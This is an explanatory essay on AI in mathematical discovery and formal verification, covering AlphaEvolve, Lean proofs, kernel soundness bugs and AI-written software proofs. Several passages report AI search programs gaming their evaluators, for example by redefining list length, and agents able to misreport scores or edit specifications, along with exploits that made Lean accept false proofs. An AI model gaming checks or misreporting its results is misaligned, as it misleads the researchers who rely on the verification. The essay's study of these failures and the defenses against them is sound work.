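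Across 54 matrix sizes, AlphaEvolve beat the best known multiplication count in 14 cases, matched it in 38 and fell short in two. Dumas and Pernet (2025) soon improved the 4 × 4 scheme in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, transforming it to use only rational coefficients. Their version works in any number system except those where 1 + 1 = 0. For arithmetic modulo 2, which is one of those exceptions, an earlier AI system had already reached 47. In March 2026, the count was still 48 in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026), which aims for greater accuracy instead. The tensor check does not measure accuracy, so a scheme that passes it can still magnify a computer's rounding errors. The multiplication count also does not include the extra additions a scheme needs.

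### What "first" means

No evaluator can determine whether a result is new. Novikov and colleagues call the 48-term scheme the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm in this setting in 56 years, but add in a footnote that algorithms with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed. Those algorithms do not correspond to sums of rank-one tensors and cannot be applied recursively to larger matrices.

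An identity that Shmuel Winograd published in 1968 shows how this is possible:

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂

The right-hand side has three multiplications instead of two, but x₁x₂ involves only the first matrix and y₁y₂ only the second, so all the entries in a row or column of the product can share them. For 4 × 4 matrices, the 16 entries need two new products each, or 32 in all. The shared products add 8 for the rows and 8 for the columns, which brings the total to 48, the same as AlphaEvolve's.

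Winograd's identity requires x₂y₂ to equal y₂x₂, which is true of numbers but not of matrices. The identity therefore fails when the entries are blocks of a larger matrix. AlphaEvolve's scheme never swaps the order of two factors, so it works on blocks. With five levels of recursion, it multiplies two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices using about 10 percent fewer multiplications than Strassen's method. The improvement is real, but people who knew the literature had to identify which class of algorithms it improves on.

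### Spheres in eleven dimensions

The kissing number of a space is the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. It is 12 in three dimensions. The exact number in eleven dimensions is unknown, but it is at most 868. AlphaEvolve raised the best known lower bound from 592 to 593.

The evidence is a list of 593 points with whole-number coordinates, none of them at the centre. Any two of the points are at least as far apart as the farthest point is from the centre. In the triangle formed by two points and the centre, the side between the points is therefore at least as long as either of the other sides. The angle opposite it, at the centre, is then the largest and must be at least 60 degrees. Two spheres that touch the central one avoid overlapping exactly when this angle is at least 60 degrees, so 593 spheres, one in the direction of each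 point, can all touch the central sphere without overlapping.

The same method proves that 12 spheres fit in three dimensions. The twelve points are those with one coordinate equal to 0 and the other two equal to 1 or −1. Each has squared distance 1 + 1 = 2 from the centre. The closest pairs, such as (1,1,0) and (1,0,1), also have squared distance 2, so the condition holds. For the 593 points, a program computes the squared distance, always a whole number, between the points in each of the 593 × 592 / 2 = 175,528 pairs and compares it with the largest squared distance from the centre.

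The search could not use this test as its score, because nearly every arrangement fails and a failure doesn't show what to change. Georgiev and colleagues instead fixed the number of spheres and used the total overlap between pairs as the score. When the total was below about 10⁻²⁰, they could use a mathematical argument to turn the approximate arrangement into an exact one.

Others have since broken the record on EinsteinArena, a public platform where AI agents run by different people share partial results and submit solutions to a published verifier. Together AI's *EinsteinArena* (2026) reports that on 8 April 2026 an agent submitted a promising arrangement whose spheres overlapped very slightly. Ordinary computer arithmetic could not resolve overlaps of that size, so the organisers had to rewrite the verifier overnight. The verifier now uses 30 to 80 significant digits, and exact arithmetic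 when the coordinates are whole numbers, according to *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026).

Even calculating to 80 digits doesn't eliminate a small overlap between spheres. The agents reduced the error to about 10⁻⁵⁰ and then noticed that most of the inner products, which encode the angles between the points, were almost whole numbers. Rounding them to exact values gave a valid arrangement of 594 spheres, and further work by agents raised the number to 604 by 11 April.

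The record for dimension 11 was still 604 in late September 2026. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) and *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31* (2026) both give this figure. AlphaEvolve's construction of 593 points held the record for less than a year, but it still proves that 593 spheres fit.

### From examples to all primes

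The sphere arrangement and the matrix scheme are each a single object, but mathematicians often want a rule that covers infinitely many cases. When an evaluator runs a program on some of those cases, the results do not prove that the program works for the rest.

Georgiev and colleagues worked on one such problem, about Kakeya sets. These sets lie in a space like that of the cap sets, with coordinates from 0 to p − 1 and arithmetic modulo a prime p. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the aim is to make it as small as possible. In what the researchers call generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve wrote programs that build such a set for any prime. The evaluator ran each program on many large primes and averaged the sizes of the sets relative to the whole space.

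In dimension 3, one construction applies to primes p that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, and it has p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points. For p = 5 the formula gives 53 of the 125 points in the space, which matches a count by hand. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, derived formulas like this one with proofs, and the researchers compared the formulas with the actual sizes for several primes. In one case, another system, AlphaProof, then translated the proof into Lean, and Lean's kernel checked the proof for all the primes it covers.

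This pipeline broke down in dimension 4. Deep Think's proof involves elliptic curves and gives the size only up to an error that grows like p^1.5, so the researchers had no exact formula to compare with their counts. The proof was also too difficult for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it by hand, as they did the proof in dimension 5. All three dimensions used the same kind of evaluator, but confidence in the general claim depends on careful human readers in dimensions 4 and 5 and on a proof assistant in the other.

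The improvements are also modest. In dimensions 4 and 5, the two leading terms in the set's size match those of an earlier construction, and only the smaller terms are better. The set in dimension 4 closely resembles the earlier one, although nobody had given AlphaEvolve the paper that contains it. For a related problem, AlphaEvolve produced a three-dimensional construction so complicated that Deep Think struggled to analyse it. The researchers simplified the idea by hand, added probabilistic arguments and proved a better bound than AlphaEvolve's construction gives.

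### Sixty-seven problems and the "cheating phenomenon"

The Kakeya problem was one of 67 that Georgiev and colleagues tried. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution in most cases, improved on it in several and fell short in others. On an earlier, smaller set of more than 50 problems, Novikov and colleagues had reported that it matched the best known solution in about 75 percent of cases and improved on it in 20 percent. The larger study lists every problem the team attempted, even briefly, as Ernest Davis had asked FunSearch's makers to do. The list is still not a random sample of mathematics, because nearly all the problems involve finding an object with a good numerical score.

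The results also depended on what the users knew. In one problem, the goal is to find a small set of integers whose differences include every number from 1 to n, and a lower score is better. AlphaEvolve could not beat the old score of 2.6571 by itself, but it reached 2.6390 after the researchers showed it code for a classical construction. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that it is best at finding objects that could already be found with known ideas but that nobody had spent the time to look for.

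They also describe evaluator exploitation, which they call the "cheating phenomenon". Some faults came from using cheap language models in the evaluation, which gave unreliable answers. Others came from testing continuous conditions only at separate points. Suppose a function has to be positive everywhere between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. The function cos(20πx) equals 1 at all eleven points but −1 halfway between them. A finer grid has the same problem, because a wave with a higher frequency can pass that test too. The evaluator can rule this out with a limit on the slope. If the function can change by at most L per unit of x and is greater than 0.05L at every grid point, it can't reach zero in between.

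The team's first problem concerns non-negative functions f with total area 1. Each shift t from 0 to 1 gives a value, the integral of f(x)f(x + t), and the aim is to choose f so that the smallest of these values is as large as possible. An explicit function reaches about 0.37, and a proof shows that no function can exceed 0.411. The researchers let AlphaEvolve propose any function, and their evaluator estimated the integrals numerically. The search always eventually found a highly irregular function for which these estimates were wrong and the score was impossibly high. The proved limit made these failures obvious, but in a problem without one, a slightly inflated score could look like a new record.

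Georgiev and colleagues write that they would now allow only bounded step functions, which are constant on intervals of a fixed width. This restriction rules out wild functions and also turns the integrals into finite sums. Between shifts that are multiples of the width, the value changes linearly, so its minimum lies at one of finitely many shifts, and a program can test them all. The team had effectively been using a sampled test, but restricting the candidates in this way would have allowed an exact one.

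### What happened when other mathematicians used it

The researchers in these studies knew the system well. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, studied 11 mathematicians from outside Google DeepMind who used AlphaEvolve on their own research problems for three months. The mathematicians created more than 2,300 experiments and published several papers on their results. Some of them rarely write code, so an AI assistant drafted the starting program and the evaluator from a plain-language description. In earlier tests inside the company, both the descriptions and the drafts were sometimes not fully correct on the first attempt.

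AlphaEvolve's programs frequently exploited flaws in the evaluator. One participant reported that the system had "created a new class type list in which it updated the meaning of length". AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluator, but these experiments used Python, in which a program can define its own kind of list and set the length that Python returns for it. An evaluator that uses this length to count points could give an empty list a score of a million. EinsteinArena's verifiers avoid this fault because agents submit plain data in a fixed format, not code.

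Some loopholes came from the need to reward partial progress. One participant was looking for a small number of hyperplanes, the higher-dimensional counterparts of planes, that together cut every edge of a shape. A score that counted only complete solutions gave the search too little guidance. Partial credit would help, but the participant warned that cutting 99 percent of the edges is very different from cutting all of them. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested a heavy penalty for each missed edge, so the search could pass through incomplete arrangements but still favour complete ones. Other participants asked for a separate score that counted only solutions without violations.

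Bäuerle and colleagues also added a critique agent, a language model that reads the experiment's design before the main run and looks for known ways to exploit it. The AlphaEvolve team based the agent's instructions on loopholes it had already met, so they are least likely to help with new ones. Participants could also test their evaluator on a small scale and look at pictures of the results before starting a search that might last for days. Participants found the critique agent useful for spotting flaws early, but exploitation remained common in longer runs. Many therefore ran a short experiment, looked at the results, repaired the evaluator and started again. Bäuerle and colleagues describe many of their support tools as simple first attempts with limited evidence of effectiveness.

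### When AlphaEvolve speeds up the verifier

In one project, AlphaEvolve worked on the verification procedure as well as on the objects. Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025), in *AI as a research partner*, used it to study MAX-4-CUT, the problem of dividing the nodes of a network into four groups so that as many links as possible run between different groups. Finding the best division is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would give fast methods for every problem in NP. The researchers asked how close to the best division a fast method could be guaranteed to come. Earlier work had proved that guaranteeing 98.83 percent of the optimum is also NP-hard, and they lowered this figure to 98.7 percent.

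The proof depends on a gadget, a small network used to translate a piece of a problem already known to be hard into a piece of MAX-4-CUT. A better gadget gives a stronger theorem about networks of every size, because the rest of the proof stays the same. Researchers used to look for gadgets largely by hand. AlphaEvolve found one with 19 nodes, in which some links have up to 1,429 times the weight of others.

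Checking such a gadget is slow because a brute-force verifier has to work through the 4¹⁹ (about 275 billion) ways to put 19 nodes into four groups. AlphaEvolve made the verification 10,000 times faster, partly by using branch and bound, which discards whole sets of cases once it has shown that none of them can matter. The search could not have covered such large gadgets without this speedup.

A verifier written by the generator might discard a case that matters, and a search that favours high scores would then tend to find gadgets that benefit from the mistake. Nagda and colleagues avoided this risk by rechecking the final gadgets with the original brute-force algorithm. An error in the fast verifier could therefore have wasted computing time or hidden a good gadget, but it could not have let a bad one into the theorem. Neither verifier checks the argument that extends a gadget to networks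 of every size. The theorem relies on proofs that people had already written for that step.

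## Machine-checked proofs written by AI

The Lean proof in the Kakeya work covered a single construction, but during 2026 AI systems used Lean on a much larger scale. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical papers in one day, many with Lean code, and teams of AI agents wrote Lean proofs tens of millions of lines long. Nobody has read the longest of these proofs in full, so confidence in them depends on the kernel and on whether each formal theorem means what mathematicians take it to mean.

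### How Lean checks a proof

These three lines of Lean define what it means for a number to be composite, then prove that two numbers are:

```
def Composite (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ a b : Nat, a * b = n
theorem c8051 : Composite 8051 := ⟨83, 97, rfl⟩
theorem c7 : Composite 7 := ⟨1, 7, rfl⟩
```

The first line defines n as composite if there are whole numbers a and b whose product is n. In the second line, `Composite 8051` is the statement, and the part after `:=` is the proof term, which Lean checks. The proof term consists of the two factors and `rfl`, short for reflexivity, which stands for the claim that both sides of an equation compute to the same value. The kernel puts 83 and 97 into the definition, multiplies them, gets 8051 and accepts the theorem. If 96 replaced 97, the product would be 7968 and the kernel would reject the proof.

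The kernel also accepts the third line, because 1 × 7 = 7, even though 7 is prime. The definition in the first line omits the requirement that both factors be greater than 1, so it makes every number composite. The kernel guarantees only that each theorem follows from the definitions as written, so only a reader who knows what "composite" should mean can notice the error.

People rarely write long proof terms by hand. They use tactics, which are commands that build parts of the term by search or calculation, and language models use the same commands. According to the Lean Language Reference, the official manual, the kernel only checks the finished terms. If the kernel is sound, a faulty tactic or a bad guess by a language model therefore leads to a rejected proof rather than a false theorem.

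Every proof also depends on axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof. Most mathematics in Lean needs only three. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Another lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal, the way 1/2 and 2/4 are the same fraction. The third picks an element from any collection that isn't empty. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms behind a theorem, including `sorry`, which a programmer can write in place of a missing step and which Lean treats as an extra axiom. The list can reveal gaps that the editor doesn't, because the editor may show a theorem as proved even though an earlier result it relies on contains a `sorry`. In advice about AI-written proofs on the Lean community's chat forum, Rute (2025) does not rule out extra axioms entirely, but estimates that each one makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

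### Proofs from an untrusted source

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the reader. It puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the malicious category. This is a sensible precaution, since evaluator exploitation requires no intent to deceive. The manual recommends four checks of increasing strength:

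| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Check marks in the editor | The kernel has accepted a proof of this theorem |
| List of axioms | Nothing the theorem depends on has a missing step or an unexpected assumption |
| lean4checker | The saved proofs pass the kernel a second time, which catches code that inserted a theorem without a check |
| comparator | The theorem matches a statement that a trusted person wrote separately, and the exported proof passes outside the sandbox where Lean built it |

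Comparator can also run the exported proof through nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents another checker, written in Lean itself, that can verify all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and takes 20 to 50 percent longer than the official kernel. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, an amateur can write such a checker, though it takes more than an afternoon. Even after all four checks, the trusted statement must be right. A user also has to trust Lean's logic, the sandbox and comparator itself, and assume that no single proof can fool all the checkers used.

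### When the formal theorem is not the intended one

Kevin Buzzard runs the Xena Project, which teaches mathematicians to use Lean. In the project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), he gives a short formal statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is 3 or more. But the formal statement uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, and it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but will never accept a proof of it.

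This mistake would soon be noticed, because every attempt at a proof would fail. A mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. Rute mentions inconsistent assumptions placed before a theorem. If a file assumes that a number is both less than 3 and greater than 5, Lean will accept a proof of anything about that number.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, the equivalent of roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most capable consumer service. About 45 percent of the papers came with Lean code. Buzzard counted 290 theorems with such code and found that in around 38 cases, or 13 percent, the code does not state the paper's main theorem.

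Paper 194, for example, presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in the accompanying Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard calls impressive but is not the conjecture. OpenAI never said that the file covered the whole result, and Buzzard suspects that the company published before some formalisations were complete. But someone who knows only that the paper has Lean code that compiles could easily think that Lean had checked the conjecture.

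OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had been formalised. Lean's kernel would have rejected the faulty step, but the episode is weak evidence that Lean code made the other papers safer. One error caused all three withdrawals, and about 55 percent of the papers had no Lean code, so an error in a randomly chosen paper would probably have been in one of those. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to repair proofs or correct statements. The Cornell mathematician Alex Townsend told Retraction Watch that more errors would probably turn up.

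### Fermat, finite groups and matrix multiplication

In 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at it. Buzzard first put the code in a sandbox, since AI-generated code could in theory delete files. Buzzard's computer then ran out of memory, and the code compiled only after Anthropic lent Buzzard a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Few people have the hardware to check this proof, though checking it is still far easier than finding it.

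Later that year, the company Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Doing one transformation after another gives a transformation in the collection, and so does undoing one. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. According to the classification, each one belongs to one of three infinite families (cyclic groups of prime order, alternating groups and groups of Lie type) or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups.

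The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by around 100 mathematicians. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and together they produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the project found a fault in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important step in the classification, and had to prove the theorem another way. Cook (2026) notes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. In this case formalisation improved on several decades of work by human readers.

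Whether the theorem is stated correctly is a separate question. The statement relies on Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, and Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 lines of it contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. These include definitions of the sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib lacks. Reading 5,600 lines is much less work than reading 43.1 million, but Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the sporadic group definitions carefully. Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it.

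That evidence is better at ruling out some errors than others. If the formal definition of a sporadic group described some other group by mistake, the real one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no valid proof could exist. But if the definition of a family were too broad, the theorem would remain true and become easier to prove. A family that included every finite simple group would make the classification trivial. A human reader therefore has to look for definitions that are too broad. Formal statements of other problems can take even more work to check. A proposed one for the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

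A result on matrix multiplication shows why some claims need a proof and not just an object to check. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest number ω for which multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^ω operations. AlphaEvolve's scheme with 48 multiplications, applied recursively, shows that ω is at most about 2.79. Other methods had lowered the bound to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2. Andreas Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI released an AI-generated proof on 24 November 2026 that ω is exactly 9/4. A faster algorithm is enough to show that ω is at most 9/4. OpenAI had published one in October, and outside researchers have since re-proved that result. Showing that ω is no lower requires ruling out every possible faster algorithm. The November paper supplies that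 half of the proof, with the exponent formalised in Lean.

### Faults in the checkers

All of these results depend on Lean's kernel being sound, and in July 2026 it was not. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. The disproof contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it.

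Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False, a statement that should have no proof. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a kernel that accepts a proof of False can be made to accept any theorem. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes at length an explanation by Leo de Moura, Lean's chief architect. The fault involved data types whose values sit inside a container of another type, such as a tree that holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles such a type by generating an auxiliary one. If the container had a parameter that its contents never used, that parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked the expression supplied for it. A meaningless expression there was enough to derive False.

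Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the bad expression, so an exploit had to send its definition directly to the kernel. The Lean team proposed a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report and soon issued new versions. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) states that the exploit worked even against comparator, the strongest of the recommended checks.

The disproof also passed a version of nanoda that was a week old. Nanoda checked the expression that the official kernel skipped, but an unrelated fault, which its users had only recently learned of, happened to let the expression through. De Moura concludes that independent checkers still help, because the false proof needed two different bugs, but that users must keep both programs up to date. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. A second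 checker gives less protection if the generator has information about the weaknesses of both, or if the two checkers share code or ideas. Lean4Lean, for example, had the same fault as the official kernel because Carneiro had reused the kernel's method of handling these types.

AI systems are finding such faults quickly. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin discovered with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean's developers repaired it a few days before the Collatz disproof appeared. The reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes three more ways to prove False, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported after using the company's internal models. One of the false proofs also passed nanoda. Another made a 32-bit counter overflow, which required a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. The developers repaired all three faults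 and added further checks to the kernel. Each exploit needed deliberately constructed input, so a mathematician is very unlikely to trigger one by accident, but the risk is greater with a generator that has tried millions of inputs and kept the ones that passed.

Some faults lie outside the kernel. To save time, a Lean proof can run compiled code and accept its answer as an axiom. The security company Trail of Bits found a function for extracting part of a text whose compiled code disagreed with its logical definition. For a piece at an enormous position, the definition gave an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole original. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) uses this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, with check marks in the editor. The list of axioms revealed the trick, because it included an extra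 one for the compiled calculation. Lean's developers completed the repair five days after the report.

Users can recheck a stored proof once someone has repaired the checker. Companies also use Lean to verify software, so an advisory from Openwall (2026), a security project, on the July kernel bug recommends rechecking existing proofs wherever security depends on them. Being able to recheck proofs this way is an advantage over human refereeing, where another referee has to start from the beginning if the first turns out to have been careless.

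### True but not new

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the website that lists these problems, objected that "open" on the site meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in papers that other mathematicians had already published. Weil deleted the announcement. Finding forgotten papers is useful, and the solutions were not in question. But the claim that they were new was false, and no proof assistant could have tested it, because a formal statement contains no information about who proved it first.

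Another Erdős problem from the same month shows the difference more clearly. Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon resolved the problem, which carried a $1,000 prize, and used ChatGPT to write the Lean proof. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026) cites their work as an example of AI-written proofs. While preparing their paper, they found that Marshall Hall had published a different counterexample in 1947, about three decades before Erdős posed the problem. They had ChatGPT formalise both counterexamples. Lean's kernel confirmed that each one works, but they learned of Hall's earlier result by reading the literature.

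### What mathematicians want besides a correct proof

A machine-checked proof is most valuable when nobody can judge the argument in any other way. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) give the example of OpenAI's solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The solutions "blow up", or become infinite in finite time, which settles one of the Millennium Prize problems. The written proof is mostly incomprehensible, but the Lean version leaves little doubt that the result is correct. Many mathematicians were still angry, partly about credit for earlier ideas and partly because the proof gave them so little understanding.

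For theorems that nobody doubted, Avigad and colleagues look for other benefits, such as reusable definitions and lemmas. They expect Claude's Fermat proof to have little lasting value, and Buzzard is continuing to formalise a more modern proof by hand. In February 2026 the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalise results on packing spheres in higher dimensions. The mathematicians already working on that project found it easier to write their own code, with AI help, than to clean up the AI's. Avigad and colleagues support formalising nearly all of mathematics but argue that a bad formalisation of existing results is worse than none. That seems too strong for the classification of finite simple groups, where formalisation revealed a wrong argument in the literature, which is useful even if nobody reuses the code.

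The Leiden Declaration (2026), which more than 2,600 people have signed and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, describes proof as a source of both certainty and understanding. Its working group warns that formal proofs can also mislead, because the translation between a formal statement and ordinary mathematics may be faulty. The group wants human authors to keep sole responsibility for correctness and citations, and suggests that journals might require a human description of the central arguments in AI-generated results. Buzzard, who is more optimistic about what Lean code can establish, sees no reason to think that OpenAI's formalisations would fail further tests and objects only to treating them as settled before anyone has run those tests.

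The signatories also raise a concern about how formal proof checking is used. Because software can check formal proofs without human help, AI companies can generate vast numbers of problems and use the results of the checks to train general-purpose models. Some companies sell these models for purposes the Declaration condemns, including warfare and mass surveillance. The Declaration therefore asks mathematicians to consider what their work makes possible, and to withdraw from it if they judge it harmful.

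## Programs proved to meet a specification

A Lean proof settles a mathematical question once the kernel accepts it and the theorem states what was intended. A proof about a program also needs a description of the machine that runs it, and that description can be wrong even if every step of the proof is right. Engineers have written proofs about programs for decades, but the cost limited them to a few small, critical programs. In autumn 2026, AI systems wrote such proofs for quantum programs that no existing computer can run and for more than a hundred software libraries.

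### Quantum programs that nobody can run yet

Describing the state of n qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, generally takes 2ⁿ numbers. One of the programs below uses 4,338 qubits, and 2⁴³³⁸ has 1,306 digits. An ordinary computer can therefore test a quantum program only if the program is small or uses a restricted set of operations that are easy to simulate. A loop like AlphaEvolve's, which runs every candidate to score it, can search only among such programs.

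In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026) check programs with proofs instead of test runs. The researchers, most of them at Google, write a specification as a Lean file that states two theorems, one about correctness and one about cost. Teams of agents running on Google's Gemini 4 then fill in the program, its claimed cost and the two proofs.

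The correctness theorem is a Hoare triple, which consists of a precondition, a program and a postcondition. It means that if the precondition holds at the start, the program finishes and the postcondition holds at the end. Suppose the program is the single line y := x + 1 and the postcondition is y ≥ 1. Replacing y with x + 1 gives x + 1 ≥ 1, so the precondition is x ≥ 0. Proofs of longer programs work backwards in the same way, one instruction at a time. In a quantum program, a condition holds to a degree between 0 and 1, much like a probability. The theorem then means that the postcondition holds after the run to at least the degree that the precondition held before it.

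For most of the problems, a circuit's score is its number of qubits multiplied by its number of T gates, a type of operation that takes a lot of resources on error-corrected quantum computers. Lower scores are better. Agents could misreport the score or change the specification in their own workspace, so an external verifier rechecks each submission against a frozen copy of the specification, using comparator, the strictest of the Lean checks described earlier. The verifier stopped broken proofs, but some candidates scored lower only because of a loophole in how a specification counted Toffoli gates, another type of operation, and their circuits were no better. Comparator can't detect such loopholes because the proofs are valid, so the researchers and their agents had to find them and revise the specifications.

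| Task | Lowest earlier cost | New cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing arcsin | more than 1.08 × 10⁸ | 3.70 × 10⁵ | more than 290 times |
| Energy loss in fusion fuel | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8 times |
| Motion of a light-sensitive molecule | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.22 times |
| Energies of an enzyme that breaks down medicines | 1.09 × 10¹² | 4.37 × 10¹¹ | 2.49 times |

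The fifth task was to search a list with several queries at once. The agents reduced the expected number of rounds of queries by a factor of up to 1.22 for finding one marked item and up to 2.57 for finding all of them.

Formal proof contributed little to the largest gain in the table. For arcsin, a routine used inside many other quantum programs, the agents first searched among circuits that an ordinary computer can test in seconds. That search alone reduced the cost to 4.15 × 10⁵, about 1/260 of the earlier figure. They then used Lean to search a wider set of circuits and reduced it by another 11 percent. The three simulations, which no computer can test, are better evidence of what proof makes possible. Their gains ranged from 2.49 to 11.8 times.

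The specification also affected how much the agents could reduce the computation. The fusion task is to simulate an alpha particle passing through hydrogen. Electrons obey the Pauli exclusion principle, so at most two can occupy the same point of the simulation's grid. The specification requires correct results only for physically possible states, and the agents used this to cut the number of steps by a factor of 12.8, although each step required 1.42 times as much computation. For the light-sensitive molecule, the specification requires correct results for impossible states too, because the researchers wanted a fair comparison with earlier work. Shirobokov and colleagues give this as an example of how a specification limits what agents can optimise. A specification can rule out good programs if it is too strict, as well as let bad ones through if it is too weak.

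None of the three simulations will run on the first error-corrected quantum computers, which researchers expect to perform about a million operations. The fusion circuit needs about 100 billion T gates on 4,338 error-corrected qubits, and a full calculation repeats it 500 times. Even the enzyme calculation needs roughly a billion T gates. The specifications do not yet cover the error-correcting code or the physical layout of the chip, so the proved resource estimates do not include everything needed to run the programs on a real machine.

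### Proofs for 123 libraries

The second project concerns software that people already use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a collaboration with Theorem, a formal verification company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source code by fuzzing. A fuzzer watches for crashes while it feeds huge numbers of varied inputs to a small test program, which passes them to the library.

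Anthropic and Theorem turned these tests into theorems, with proofs covering 239 test programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Each theorem states that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on every input smaller than 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, while a fuzzer trying a billion inputs a second for a century would test about 3 × 10¹⁸, a 19-digit number.

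The proofs are in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives their total length in its title. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the length at about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions.

Some of the programs could not be proved safe at first because they contained bugs. OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, where certain inputs made the program write past the end of a block of memory. Attackers can often use such errors to take control of a computer. When Claude patched a bug before completing a proof, the proof applies only to the patched version, so anyone running the old version still has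 the bug.

Anthropic's project is usually compared with seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system) whose verification took 20 person-years. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that seL4 has 8,700 lines of C code and 200,000 lines of proof. The proof shows that the kernel does what a detailed specification requires. Anthropic's project took a few weeks, but most of its proofs show only that a program does not crash, so an image library that returned a blank picture for every file could pass.

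The weaker property, that a library doesn't crash, needs almost no new specification because every library should have it. There is no equally simple rule for computing the right answer, let alone for the safety of a whole AI system, which some researchers hope to prove. A public standard can sometimes define the right answer. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, conforms to the published standard.

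The rules for most software are implicit, and programs can break them without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls these failures logic bugs and notes that they rarely trigger anything an automated tool can detect. The company's researchers tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best. Searching this way can uncover bugs that the no-crash theorems don't cover, but it can't show that none remain.

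### The machine and the compiler

A proof about source code applies to the running program only if the compiler correctly translates the code into machine instructions. Anthropic and Theorem avoided relying on the compiler by proving theorems about the compiled programs. However, they compiled the programs for RISC-V chips, and most laptops use the x86 instruction set. The proofs do not apply to the same library compiled for an x86 laptop, because the instructions are different.

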